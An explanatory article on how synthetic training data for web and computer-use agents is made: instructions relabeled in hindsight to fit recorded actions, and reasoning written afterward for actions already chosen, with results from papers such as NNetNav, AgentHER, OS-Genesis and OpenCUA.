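# Hindsight task relabeling and retrofitted rationales in synthetic agent trajectories

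## What is a demonstration written in hindsight, and why make one?

Hindsight relabeling is a way of making training data for AI agents. After a person or program acts, an annotator, usually a language model, reads the record and writes an instruction that the actions happen to fulfil. In a related practice, a model is shown which button the agent pressed and writes a short explanation of why to press it. Developers use both methods to train agents that operate websites and desktop software, because records of clicks and keystrokes are plentiful but few include a purpose and reasoning.

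### Agents, trajectories and supervised fine-tuning

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts its behavior to the feedback. A web or computer-use agent is a language model inside a program that passes it the current screen and carries out its commands. The browser agents trained in *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu et al., 2024) read each page as structured text. The newer agent in *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) receives only screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard events. It scores 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

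A run begins with an instruction $g$, a request in ordinary language. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, writes a thought $z_t$ and issues an action $a_t$. The thought is a short text that gives a reason for the action. In an example from Murty and colleagues, the agent writes that its task is to buy a mug and that it should therefore click the "buy now" button, and then it issues the click. A trajectory is the record of the whole run:

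$$\tau = (o_1, z_1, a_1, \; o_2, z_2, a_2, \; \ldots, \; o_T, z_T, a_T)$$

Thoughts also serve as memory. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* keeps at most 20 screenshots in context. A placeholder replaces each older screenshot, but the thoughts and actions from those steps stay. Late in a long task, they may be the agent's only record of the early screens.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images and trains it further to reproduce trajectories. Each step becomes one exercise: given the instruction and the history $h_t = (o_1, z_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, predict the recorded thought and action. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum small:

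$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log p_\theta(z_t \mid g, h_t) + \log p_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t, z_t) \Big]$$

The first term is low when the model assigns high probability to the recorded thought, and the second is low when it assigns high probability to the recorded action after that thought. The sum doesn't depend on whether the action worked, or on whether somebody wrote $g$ before the first click or a week later. Murty and colleagues turned about 10,000 demonstrations into 100,000 such exercises.

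After imitation, strong agents usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Imitation still accounts for much of their performance. In the final training round of *Qwen-CUA*, reinforcement learning raised the score on held-out tasks only from 0.734 to 0.770.

### Forward and backward order

In forward collection, an agent or a person tries to carry out an instruction that has already been written. When the process is fully automated, a model writes a plausible request based on a site's landing page, an agent attempts it, and a filter discards the attempts that seem to have failed. Murty and colleagues call this order "instruction-first" and their own "interaction-first". The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls exploring first and writing the task afterward "reverse synthesis", and lists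 it as common for agents that operate graphical interfaces or do research online.

Instructions written in hindsight vary in how closely they match what happened. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a click that opens a dropdown menu. From the screens before and after the click, a model first writes "click the dropdown to display options", which is exactly what happened. It then writes a broader task that the click might belong to, "configure application settings". No settings have been configured at that point, and Sun and colleagues have an agent carry out the broader instruction from the start.

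The reasoning can be written after the actions even when the instruction was written before them. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded people at work on their own computers, then had a language model write the reasoning for each step, given the person's action. *Qwen-CUA* did the same with its human recordings. The order is sometimes mixed within one dataset. The annotators for *OpenCUA* described their own goals, and a model later rewrote the vague descriptions to fit the recordings better.

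The decision about which steps to keep can also wait until the outcome is known. In *OpenCUA*, a model compares the screens before and after each action, and training skips the steps the model judges wrong or redundant. A screenshot taken at the instant of a click may reveal the answer by showing the pointer already on the right button, so *OpenCUA* goes back to a frame from before the mouse began to move.

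### Reasons for working backward

Human demonstrations take many people and a lot of time. Wang and colleagues needed 634 part-time annotators and six months for about 22,000 tasks. The annotation cost about $20,000, or roughly 90 cents per task. The average task had 18.6 steps, so each step cost about 5 cents. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) reports that AgentTrek, a pipeline in which a model carries out the tasks, produced about 10,400 trajectories for $5,726.70 in model fees. That is about 55 cents for a trajectory of about 12 steps, nearly the same price per step as the human demonstrations. A similar pipeline, Explorer, costs about 28 cents per trajectory, according to *Activity Frames* (2026). On short tasks, automation is therefore more certain to save labor and calendar time than money.

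Long tasks are also laborious to check. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gathered 850 human recordings, 166 hours in all, for a benchmark whose median item has 121 steps. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours confirming that 850 deliberately mismatched pairs of recording and instruction did not match. Only 523 of the 850 pairs that should have matched survived review, which shows that people who set out to follow an instruction do not always leave a record that clearly fulfils it.

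Having a model invent the instructions instead of people creates a different problem, because the model does not know the site. Murty and colleagues point out that "Delete the first post on r/callofdutyfans" is a sensible request for a forum but may be impossible to carry out there. The model can also miss tasks that are feasible. Someone who has seen only the front page of a code-hosting site would not think to write "Find information about Eric Bailey's contributions to the byteblaze project", because the names are several pages deep. An explorer that has visited those pages can supply the names, and an instruction that accurately describes what it did is feasible by definition. Exploration still has limits, and *Activity Frames* notes that synthetic trajectories are thin wherever a routine depends on a login and private data.

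Forward collection with a model also produces many failures. For *ComputerSD* (2026), a model attempted each of 222 tasks eight times, and 1,006 of the 1,776 trajectories failed. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) estimates that standard pipelines discard 60 to 75 percent of the trajectories they collect. Ding's example is an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one priced just above the cap. The run fails as a purchase under the cap, but it is a complete and correct comparison of seven suppliers. Relabeling is also cheap, since Ding processed 3,000 failed trajectories for 2.98 dollars.

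It is less clear how much of the discarded material is worth relabeling. Ding describes failed runs as coherent work toward the wrong goal. In *ComputerSD*, however, a stronger model judged 59.9 percent of all steps incorrect, including steps from successful runs. This figure does not refute Ding, because the model judged the steps against the original task, and a step that is wrong for one task can be right for another. But it does make it unlikely that most failed runs would be clean demonstrations if only their task descriptions were changed.

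The last reason to write a demonstration in hindsight is to supply missing thoughts, and it has the most direct experimental support. A recording of someone's clicks contains no reasoning. Closed commercial models reason before they act, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoT-Factory* that developers often withhold that text. Training on the actions alone works badly. The small model that Zhu and colleagues used succeeded about 18 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on trajectories without thoughts lowered its success rate to 3.33 percent, while fine-tuning on the same trajectories with their original thoughts raised it to 28.46 percent.

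*OpenCUA* reports a similar result. Direct training on about 27,000 human trajectories gave a success rate of 4.4 percent on the OSWorld benchmark. Wang and colleagues then changed several things at once, including the thoughts, the number of past screenshots and the mix of training data, so their result isolates the effect of thoughts less well than Zhu and colleagues' does.

### Origins in reinforcement learning

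The standard reference for assigning goals afterward is *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method for training robots. It starts with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the failure, even though it is useful to know that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

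"Hindsight Experience Replay" defines a test $f_g(s)$ for every goal $g$, which equals 1 if the state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the test equals 1. The paper also assumes a mapping $m$ that returns, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$. In the simplest version, after an episode that ends in state $s_T$, the algorithm stores each step twice, once under the original goal $g$ and once under the goal $m(s_T)$, with the reward recalculated for that goal.

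The substitution is sound because a goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them, so the record of what followed each action remains true under any goal. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. In a toy problem, the agent had to turn one row of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm handled rows of up to 13 bits on its own and 50 bits with hindsight replay.

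When a goal is given in language rather than as a point in space, relabeling requires a way to decide which sentence a state satisfies. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu et al., 2019) uses a program that generates the sentence from the internal state of a game. If an agent told "Go to the armor" reaches a blue torch instead, it gets credit for "Go to blue torch". The same end state may also satisfy "Reach the largest blue object", so one trajectory can support several instructions. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin et al., 2019) trains a model to write the new instruction, using the agent's own earlier successes as examples.

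In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020), human operators with no assigned task steered a simulated robot, opening drawers and moving blocks. Annotators then watched short clips of this play and wrote the instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. The method needed these instructions for less than 1 percent of the data and used the final image of each clip as the goal for the rest.

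Three years later, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, replaced the annotators with a vision-language model. The model named the object that a simulated agent had lifted, using the last frame of each run. Only 54.7 percent of its labels contained the expected name. Even so, an agent trained on them lifted the requested object 64.4 percent of the time, up from 7.1 percent before training on them, compared with 97.9 percent for perfect labels. To save computation, they kept only the last five seconds of each run, and found that the full runs would have added little.

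Andrychowicz and colleagues replay every episode under the goal it missed as well as under the new one, and Chan and colleagues found that their agent needed examples of goals it had not achieved. Lynch and Sermanet, and Sumers and colleagues, instead trained by imitation, as most builders of web agents now do with relabeled data. Supervised fine-tuning on a relabeled trajectory gives the learner the new instruction and the old actions as a correct pair, with no record that the agent missed its original goal.

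### The eight menus

Suppose an agent with no particular task is exploring a program it has never seen. The program has eight menus, and nothing on the opening screen indicates which one contains the command "Export data". The agent opens several menus before finding it. A pipeline then turns this run into a demonstration. It keeps only the last click, which opened the right menu, and adds the instruction "Export my data". Before the click, it inserts the thought that export is usually in that menu.

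Each part of the demonstration looks fine on its own. The click opens the menu that contains the command, a user might well give the instruction, and the thought matches the click. But the explorer did not know where the command was. Unlike the hockey player, who could see the net, it could not see what was in a menu until it opened it. It found the right menu by looking in the wrong ones first, and the demonstration leaves out both those menus and any sign that the location was in doubt.

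In many programs, a good guess about where the export command is would be correct, so guessing is a reasonable first move. The difficulty comes when a program puts the command somewhere else. An agent trained on thousands of such demonstrations might learn to open the usual menu, see that the command is missing, and try the next one. Or it might learn only to click where the command usually is and confidently explain why it must be there, which leaves it with no useful next step when it isn't.

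## How are instructions written to fit actions already taken?

A finished run usually contains steps that its new instruction does not call for. The explorer that found "Export data" had also opened several menus unrelated to exporting. A pipeline can leave those steps in place under the new instruction, have a model choose better actions for the same screens, or have an agent carry out the new task from the start. These options differ in how much of the annotator's knowledge of the outcome ends up in the training data.

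### Keeping the recorded actions

Ding's *AgentHER* takes failed runs and rewrites their instructions, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. A model assigns each run to one of six failure types, such as an unfinished task or a violated constraint, and gives it a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, with lower weights for more serious errors. The pipeline discards runs with a weight below 0.3 and runs that crashed without finding anything out. The model then lists what the agent achieved and observed, and is told not to infer anything further. GPT-4o mini uses this list to write a request that the run would satisfy. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, checks the request against the run.

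Both models must report a confidence above a threshold, which worked best at 0.5. GPT-4o mini gets up to three attempts. If none passes, the algorithm can still accept a request that GPT-4o mini rated slightly below the threshold, without a check by the second model.

In one example from a code-hosting site, the user wanted a list of their open issues that had not been updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for those updated in the last 30 days, got eight, and reported that none were stale. The new instruction was to list all open issues assigned to the user, with labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidence of 0.86 and 0.91, on the grounds that the site had returned 11 issues with the required details. But the agent's final message still answers the old request, and seems to answer it wrongly, since three of the 11 issues had no recent update. Those three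 are also missing from the answer to the new request.

Ding trains on the relabeled runs in two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, with each run's loss multiplied by $w$. The other is preference training, in which a model learns to favor one option over another. Here both options contain the same trajectory $\tau$, once under the new instruction $\hat g$ and once under the original $g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid \hat g)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid \hat g)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid g)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid g)}\right)$$

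The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trajectory becomes more likely under the instruction it fulfils and less likely under the one it missed. Preference training therefore recovers some of the information that plain imitation of relabeled runs discards. Without preference training, the success rate was 2.5 points lower.

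The test used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a deliberately weak choice of agent, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 of the tasks. The pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failures. The other 200 tasks served for evaluation, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave these results:

| Training data | Success on the 200 tasks |
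|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The 3,000 failures under their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failures relabeled with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Failures relabeled to fit, one judge | 25.7% |
| Failures relabeled to fit, two judges | 26.5% |

The 13.9 percent result controls for the volume of data, and relabeling clearly adds a good deal beyond volume. More surprisingly, training with random instructions beats training on successes alone by 2.6 points, so about 30 percent of the 8.7-point gain from relabeling did not require the instructions to fit the actions. The remaining 6.1 points did. Presumably the 2.6 points came from a model learning which actions a site accepts and how to format them. The three other models that Ding trained gained between 7.6 and 8.4 points over successes alone.

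Three doctoral students judged whether a sample of accepted runs were correct and complete demonstrations of their new instructions. They rejected 5.9 percent of the pairs that had passed one judge and 2.9 percent of those that had passed both. Removing the confidence threshold raised the share of bad pairs to 15 percent and lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent. The paper presents the run about stale issues as an example of good relabeling, but that run would arguably fail the students' test, so the true share of bad pairs may be higher than 2.9 percent.

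None of these checks covers the agent's thoughts. Ding's training format reconstructs the chain of thought from the original run. In the code-hosting example, that would include any reasoning about which issues were stale, even though the new instruction doesn't mention staleness. The first stage removes runs with contradictory reasoning, but it happens before the new instruction exists. The second judge checks whether the run supports every claim in the instruction, but not whether the instruction explains every step of the run. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore train the model to produce thoughts whose reasons don't appear in its instruction.

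Ding tried the obvious remedy of rewriting the steps as well, using an adapted version of ECHO, a method that lets a model revise both the goal and the steps. The resulting agent succeeded on 21.6 percent of the tasks, 4.9 percentage points less than with the steps left alone. Ding's explanation is that rewriting can amplify errors in the reasoning, though the adaptation itself may also have lowered the success rate.

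Failures become less useful as the agent improves. When Ding used the trained agents to collect new failures in two more rounds, the share that passed the judges fell from 71.5 to 68.4 and then 66.0 percent, while the agents' success rate rose to 27.9 and then 28.2 percent.

*Learn-by-Interact* (Su, Sun et al., 2025) also keeps the actions but cuts each run into pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a page of documentation, invents three tasks and attempts them. For every unbroken stretch of each run, a model writes a new instruction that either summarizes the steps or states their purpose. A run with $n$ actions has $n(n+1)/2$ such stretches, so 13 actions can yield 91 demonstrations.

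In one example, the task was to load a file from Google Drive into BigQuery, a database service, but the agent selected Google Cloud Storage as the source. The whole run becomes a demonstration of linking a file from Google Cloud Storage, and one click in the middle becomes a demonstration of pressing the "create table" button. Two models then review each pair of instruction and actions, and both must find the actions natural, coherent and consistent with the instruction.

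This training raised the WebArena success rate of Codestral-22B, an open coding model, from 4.7 to 27.8 percent. Training on the same runs under their original instructions raised it only to 10.2 percent. Su and colleagues credit both the quality and the quantity of the relabeled data, but the comparison does not separate the two, since relabeling turned 10,734 runs into 109,276 demonstrations. In another experiment, they capped the relabeled data at 200 million tokens and the best mixture reached only 15.4 percent, which suggests that volume accounts for much of the gain.

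The trajectories are defined as observations and actions alone, so no old thoughts remain to conflict with the new instruction. But cutting up a run can remove the agent's search. For example, a stretch that begins on the page with the "create table" button omits the steps the agent took to reach that page. In the experiment with capped data, stretches of fewer than five steps gave a success rate of 13.5 percent, and stretches of ten or more gave 10.6 percent. Short procedures probably help because they recur in many tasks, though they leave the learner little to search for.

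### Choosing new actions for the recorded screens

Murty and colleagues give NNetNav's exploration some direction by prompting the model with a description of a type of person and having it simulate a task that this person might perform, in no more than 40 actions. After each action, the model describes in a sentence or two how the page changed. Every four actions, it uses these descriptions to guess what the user asked for and scores how well the run fits the guess. The run ends if the fit is poor. Otherwise, the pipeline saves the run so far as a demonstration and exploration continues, so one long run can supply several demonstrations of increasing length.

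The rule rests on the idea that complex tasks consist of simpler ones. If a model can't describe the first steps as a task, the run is unlikely to become a good demonstration later. Early stopping saves a lot of computation. On WebArena, it ended more than 60 percent of the runs after 16 actions. But it may also remove some of the most useful examples of searching. An agent that has opened four wrong menus hasn't yet done anything that sounds like a task, and a low score at that point would end the run before the agent found the right menu.

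Murty and colleagues replace the explorer's actions because it didn't choose them with the final instruction in mind. For each recorded screen $o_i$, a model receives the new instruction, the screen and the earlier actions, and chooses a new action $\hat a_i$. It does not see what the explorer did next or where the run ended, so hindsight can affect the new action only through the instruction. A model also writes a closing step from the instruction and the last page, because the explorer had no user to reply to.

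The screens themselves do not change. Each one still follows from the explorer's action $a_i$:

$$o_{i+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid o_i, a_i), \quad \text{not} \quad P(\,\cdot \mid o_i, \hat a_i)$$

Suppose the explorer in the program with eight menus opened Edit, then View, then found the export command under Tools. A model shown the opening screen and the instruction "Export my data" might well choose File, but the next recorded screen shows the Edit menu open. If the learner's history lists the new actions, the learner will see a click on File followed by an open Edit menu, which misrepresents how the program works. If the history keeps the old actions, each exercise makes sense on its own, but its target is a click that nobody made.

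The mismatch also gives the learner a useful example: a screen where the wrong menu is open and the command is missing, paired with a model's choice of where to look next. A demonstration that keeps only the click on Tools has no such screen. But the model may never choose Tools, in which case the demonstration shows the command without any action that leads to it.

NNetNav's main dataset mixes exploration runs with runs in which the agent had the instruction from the start. For every instruction found by exploration, an agent also carried out the task twice from the beginning, and the scoring model picked the best of these two runs and the original.

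### Carrying out the new task from the start

An earlier method by some of the same researchers goes back and forth between labeling and acting. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, begin with an exploratory run and have a model write an instruction for it. An agent then attempts that instruction from the start, the labeler describes the new run, and so on for up to five rounds, until a filter judges that instruction and run match. If $p_{k-1}(\tau')$ is the probability of a run $\tau'$ after $k-1$ rounds, the next round gives:

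$$p_k(\tau) = \sum_{\tau',\, g'} p_{k-1}(\tau') \; p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau') \; p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g')$$

A type of run becomes more common when the agent tends to produce it in response to the labeler's descriptions. Runs that are hard to describe become rarer, as do runs the agent produced by luck and cannot repeat.

The researchers tested BAGEL on ten difficult tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages. They put the demonstrations in a PaLM 2 model's prompt as examples, without fine-tuning it. The average score was 46.8 out of 100 without demonstrations, 53.0 with exploratory runs labeled once, and 61.0 with demonstrations from the full procedure.

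As in AgentHER, some of the benefit did not depend on correct labels. On ToolQA, a set of questions that require databases and other tools, correctly paired demonstrations beat demonstrations with shuffled instructions by only 0.8 points.

The tasks kept by this process can differ from the ones users set. Every demonstration for BAGEL's flight-booking page was for a flight in December. On a search page, the demonstrations included opening the second result for a term. One test task was to open the ninth, which required the agent to move to another page of results and keep count, and the agent failed. The labeler can describe only what an agent has done, so an agent that explores too cautiously leads to easy instructions.

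*OS-Genesis* gives cleaner evidence on whether instructions grounded in exploration are better than invented ones. It uses a simple program to click through the interface of a phone app or website, then derives tasks from those clicks. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o carry out these tasks and, for comparison, tasks it had invented from opening screens. The two datasets were the same size and differed mainly in where the instructions came from. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded on 17.41 percent of the tasks in AndroidWorld, which run on a simulated phone, after training on the OS-Genesis data, and on 6.25 percent after training on the invented tasks.

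In another test, the instructions from exploration did better than 500 tasks written by people. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the human tasks did not fit the state of the apps, and that GPT-4o sometimes misread what the writers meant. This result applies to training data that a model has to produce by itself, and doesn't show that people write worse instructions in general.

OS-Genesis also keeps many imperfect runs. A model rates each one from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence, and training draws run $i$ with a probability proportional to its rating $R_i$:

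$$P(i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k}$$

A run rated 5 appears five times as often as a run rated 1. Some detours and unfinished attempts stay in the data, but redundant steps lower a run's rating, so the model trains on goal-directed runs more often.

Rerunning a relabeled task also tests the label. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) took failed runs, had a model write a task that the agent's behavior would have solved, and ran the agent on that task. This turned about half of the failures into successes. In the other half, the agent failed at a task it had supposedly just completed, either because the label did not fit or because the first run had succeeded in a way the agent could not reproduce. A pipeline that keeps the original actions would have to catch those cases by reading the record. Kirtania and colleagues use the runs to write recipes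 for the agent to consult, not to train it.

Re-execution removes hindsight from the actions, because on a second run the agent has only the information available at each step. Some hindsight remains in the instruction, which was written after someone had visited the site and found what the task requires. For example, exploration can produce the task "Export my data" only if the explorer sees an export command. Agents trained on such tasks may get plenty of practice at finding things but almost none at concluding that something isn't there.

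*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the task change during the run. GPT-4o looks at a site's homepage, proposes a general task and takes the first action. After each further action, it rewrites the task to fit what has happened so far. When the run is over, it writes a final instruction that describes the goal but not how the agent reached it. About 53,000 distinct proposals became 81,000 distinct tasks in this way.

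The paper illustrates the process with a shopping trip. The first task is to find the day's deals on Amazon, so the agent clicks on "Today's Deals". The task then becomes to buy something with at least 30 percent off, and the agent clicks on a Wi-Fi router with a 36 percent discount. The final instruction is to buy that router, by name. The first click made sense for the original task but is odd for the final one, because a shopper who wants a certain router would search for it by name and have no reason to expect it among the deals. An agent that imitates this run learns to open the deals page even though nothing in the instruction suggests the router is there.

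An instruction written to fit a completed run may still be hard to carry out. Pahuja and colleagues generated 100 more tasks with the same pipeline and gave them to several agents as fixed instructions. GPT-4o completed 16 percent of them, although it had produced the runs the tasks came from. The two fine-tuned agents completed 17 and 18 percent. Live websites change and block automated visitors, which must explain some of these failures, but it is also much easier for an agent to reach some result that can be described afterward than one specified in advance.

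The automatic check on these demonstrations is fairly loose. In a sample of 100 runs, the verifying model accepted 53, and human reviewers judged 14 of those to be failures. There were two especially common faults. Some recorded clicks did not match their descriptions, which misled the model that wrote the final instruction, and some final instructions included conditions the run had not met.

Before training, Pahuja and colleagues also dropped every run with more than two scrolling actions to keep the agent from scrolling too much, which cut the set from 40,000 runs to about 30,000. Agents often scroll to find something on a long page, so the filter probably removed many of the runs in which the agent had to search hardest.

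### Explored runs against fresh runs

Murty and colleagues compared the main options in one small experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, separately on three datasets produced by GPT-4o mini. For the first, GPT-4o mini invented instructions from a landing page and then carried them out. The second was NNetNav data, with exploratory runs and re-annotated actions. For the third, they kept the NNetNav instructions but discarded the runs, and GPT-4o mini carried out each instruction from the start.

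| Training data | MiniWoB++, mean reward | WebArena, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Invented instructions, carried out forward | 0.28 | 4.2% |
| NNetNav instructions, carried out forward | 0.36 | 6.0% |
| NNetNav instructions with the explored runs | 0.48 | 7.2% |

Replacing invented instructions with ones from exploration added 0.08 on MiniWoB++ and 1.8 points on WebArena, which agrees with the OS-Genesis result. Keeping the explored runs instead of collecting fresh ones added a further 0.12 and 1.2 points, respectively. The reason for this further gain is not obvious, because an agent in a fresh run pursues the instruction from its first step, whereas the explorer was doing something else or had no particular goal for part of the time.

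Murty and colleagues point out that NNetNav writes the instruction after the run, so the instruction should fit it. When GPT-4o mini starts a fresh run from an instruction, the run can contain only what the model can do on request. If the model doesn't understand how a site's date picker works, its attempt will fail or show the misunderstanding. If the same model gets the date picker to work by chance while exploring, the run records screens that the model would not have reached on purpose.

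The re-annotation suggests another explanation. In both NNetNav conditions, GPT-4o mini chose the target actions given the same instruction, so the datasets differ mainly in the screens it was shown. The explored runs probably include more off-course screens, each paired with a reasonable next action. A model trained on such screens may recover better from its own mistakes. The experiment did not test this. It also had no condition that kept the explorer's original actions, so it can't show how much the re-annotation contributed.

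The experiment was also small. It used 50 exploration runs per website for WebArena and 80 per page for MiniWoB++, and the MiniWoB++ test covered eight tasks with 20 variations each. The 1.2-point advantage on WebArena is about ten tasks out of 812, and another round of training could plausibly erase it. The advantage on MiniWoB++ is larger, but those pages are simple and artificial. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a fresh run must be the better demonstration because its agent had the instruction from the beginning.

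A model can also learn from its own exploration. Llama-3.1-8B explored the WebArena sites, labeled its own runs and trained on the 302 resulting demonstrations. Its average success rate rose from 1.0 to 5.3 percent. All of the improvement came from the shopping and map sites, and the model still solved no tasks on the other three.

### Performance on other sites

Murty and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on WebArena from 1.0 to 16.3 percent by training it on NNetNav data from WebArena's own sites. Training it instead on data from live websites raised its score from 4.4 to 35.2 percent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on those live sites. These were leading results in 2024 for agents trained without human supervision. Agents such as Qwen-CUA now complete most of the tasks in much harder tests, so these scores and the 2024 scores for BAGEL and OS-Genesis are of historical interest.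 The comparisons between training sets are still informative because they show what the demonstrations taught.

Much of what the model learned was specific to the sites in its training data. Training only on live websites gave a success rate of 9.5 percent on WebArena, against 16.3 percent for training on WebArena's own sites. On WebArena's copy of GitLab, the figures were 5.6 and 18.4 percent, even though the live data included GitHub, which serves the same purpose with a different layout. Some of the learning did carry over, since 9.5 percent is far above the untrained model's 1.0 percent.

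On the map site, an agent trained only on WebArena's sites solved 15.6 percent of the tasks, and adding the live data lowered this to 10.9 percent. Murty and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on both had learned from Google Maps to type loosely worded searches, which WebArena's simpler map cannot interpret.

Ding found broader transfer from relabeled WebArena runs. The test was ToolBench, where tasks involve calls to online services and no web pages. Training on successful WebArena runs alone raised the share of tasks solved from 44.6 to 57.1 percent, and a model trained on the relabeled runs reached 66.6 percent. Ding takes this as a sign that the model learned to plan. Some of the transfer may simply be the habit of working in steps and formatting each one correctly, because the successful runs alone also helped and a web shop has little in common with these services.

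Murty and colleagues also examined how their agents failed. They wrote comments on four to six failed runs per website, and GPT-4 grouped the comments and scored the runs on five abilities. The agents were good at operating buttons and fields and entering searches, but bad at avoiding loops and redundant steps and at finding information that took several queries to piece together. One agent worked out that Cornell maintains arXiv and reached the university's site, but could not find the section with undergraduate enrollment. The analysis does not show that hindsight relabeling caused these weaknesses, because agents trained in other ways have them too and it includes no agent trained on forward runs for comparison.

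## How are thoughts written for actions already chosen?

To supply the reasoning missing from a recording, a model looks at each action and writes a thought that could have come before it. Showing the model more of what happened next makes it easier to write a convincing thought, but also easier to write one that no agent could have had at the time.

### From answers to actions

An early form of the technique was for answering questions. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning for each question and kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. This alone would have given the model nothing to learn from the questions it got wrong, so for those they supplied the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it, which they called rationalization. They then removed the hint and fine-tuned the model on the question,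 the reasoning and the answer, as if it had reasoned without the hint.

*ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for agents. At some steps, the agent tries a randomly sampled action. A second model, ActRe, then writes a reason for the action, which goes before it in the record. The reward at the end of the run separates useful trajectories from bad ones. Unlike a correct answer to a question, which usually has a sound derivation even if the model doesn't find it, a randomly sampled action has no reason behind it until ActRe writes one.

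An agent that thinks before it acts draws its thought $z_t$ from $p(z_t \mid g, h_t)$. A writer who already knows the action should ideally draw from this distribution instead:

$$p(z_t \mid g, h_t, a_t) \;\propto\; p(z_t \mid g, h_t)\; p(a_t \mid g, h_t, z_t)$$

The first factor is the probability that the agent would have the thought in this situation. The second is the probability that the thought would lead to the recorded action. If the action came from the same agent, the data would contain the same mix of thoughts and actions as if the agent had thought first, so writing the thought with the action already known does no harm by itself.

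Writing thoughts for actions already chosen can do harm when the actions came from someone who knew more than the agent. Suppose an agent facing a program with eight menus, one of them right, picks a menu at random. Nine times out of ten it thinks "I'll try one of these", and otherwise it confidently names the menu it picked. An ideal writer explaining a click on the right menu would still produce the confident thought one time in ten. But the agent's own confident thoughts would be right only one time in eight, while those written for a demonstrator who knew the right menu would be right every time, so a learner trained on them would see no examples of misplaced confidence.

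In practice, the writers of these thoughts also fall short of this ideal. They are often stronger models than the learner, prompted to give a persuasive reason, and many are given more information than the action alone.

### What the writer sees

Five pipelines differ in how much they show the writer of the thoughts. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) and *OpenCUA* (Wang and colleagues) start from recordings of people and show the writer the action the person chose. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model's exploration of phone apps and also shows the screen after the action. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses YouTube tutorial videos and adds what the presenter said during the following minute. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a writer that knows the whole path, but its algorithm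 gives the writer much less.

The last column of this table gives invented thoughts for a click on Tools, the menu that contains the export command in the eight-menu program.

| Pipeline | What the writer sees that the agent could not | A thought it could write |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The chosen action, the name of the clicked element and red marks on the screen | "Export is probably under Tools." |
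| Wang and colleagues | The chosen action, a red marker and an enlarged view of the target | "Tools is the logical place to look." |
| Xue and colleagues, algorithm | The chosen action and, in recovery runs, the cause of an earlier failure | "I failed before because I chose File." |
| Kang and colleagues | The chosen action and the next screen | "Opening Tools will show the export command." |
| Lu and colleagues | The chosen action, the next screen and speech from up to a minute later | "I'll open Tools and then save a spreadsheet." |
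| Xue and colleagues, prose | The whole path | "Three more clicks will finish the export." |

### Writers that see the chosen action

In a study by He and colleagues, two people recorded 312 Windows tasks in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then went through each recording in order and wrote a thought for each step. For every step, it received the task, the current screenshot, the chosen action, and the earlier actions with the thoughts it had already written for them. It did not see later steps, so the thoughts could not draw on them.

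The researchers instruct the model to write as if it were thinking in real time, without hindsight, and not to mention the red marks they added to the screenshot to show where the person clicked. These rules control the wording better than the content. A model shown that the person clicked on Tools can avoid mentioning the red marks and still produce a reason for preferring Tools to File.

The prompt allows for exploration by including questions about whether the previous action had the intended effect and whether the person is exploring because earlier attempts failed. But the recordings may contain little exploration, because the annotators could discard unsatisfactory runs and a set of rules removed steps with errors.

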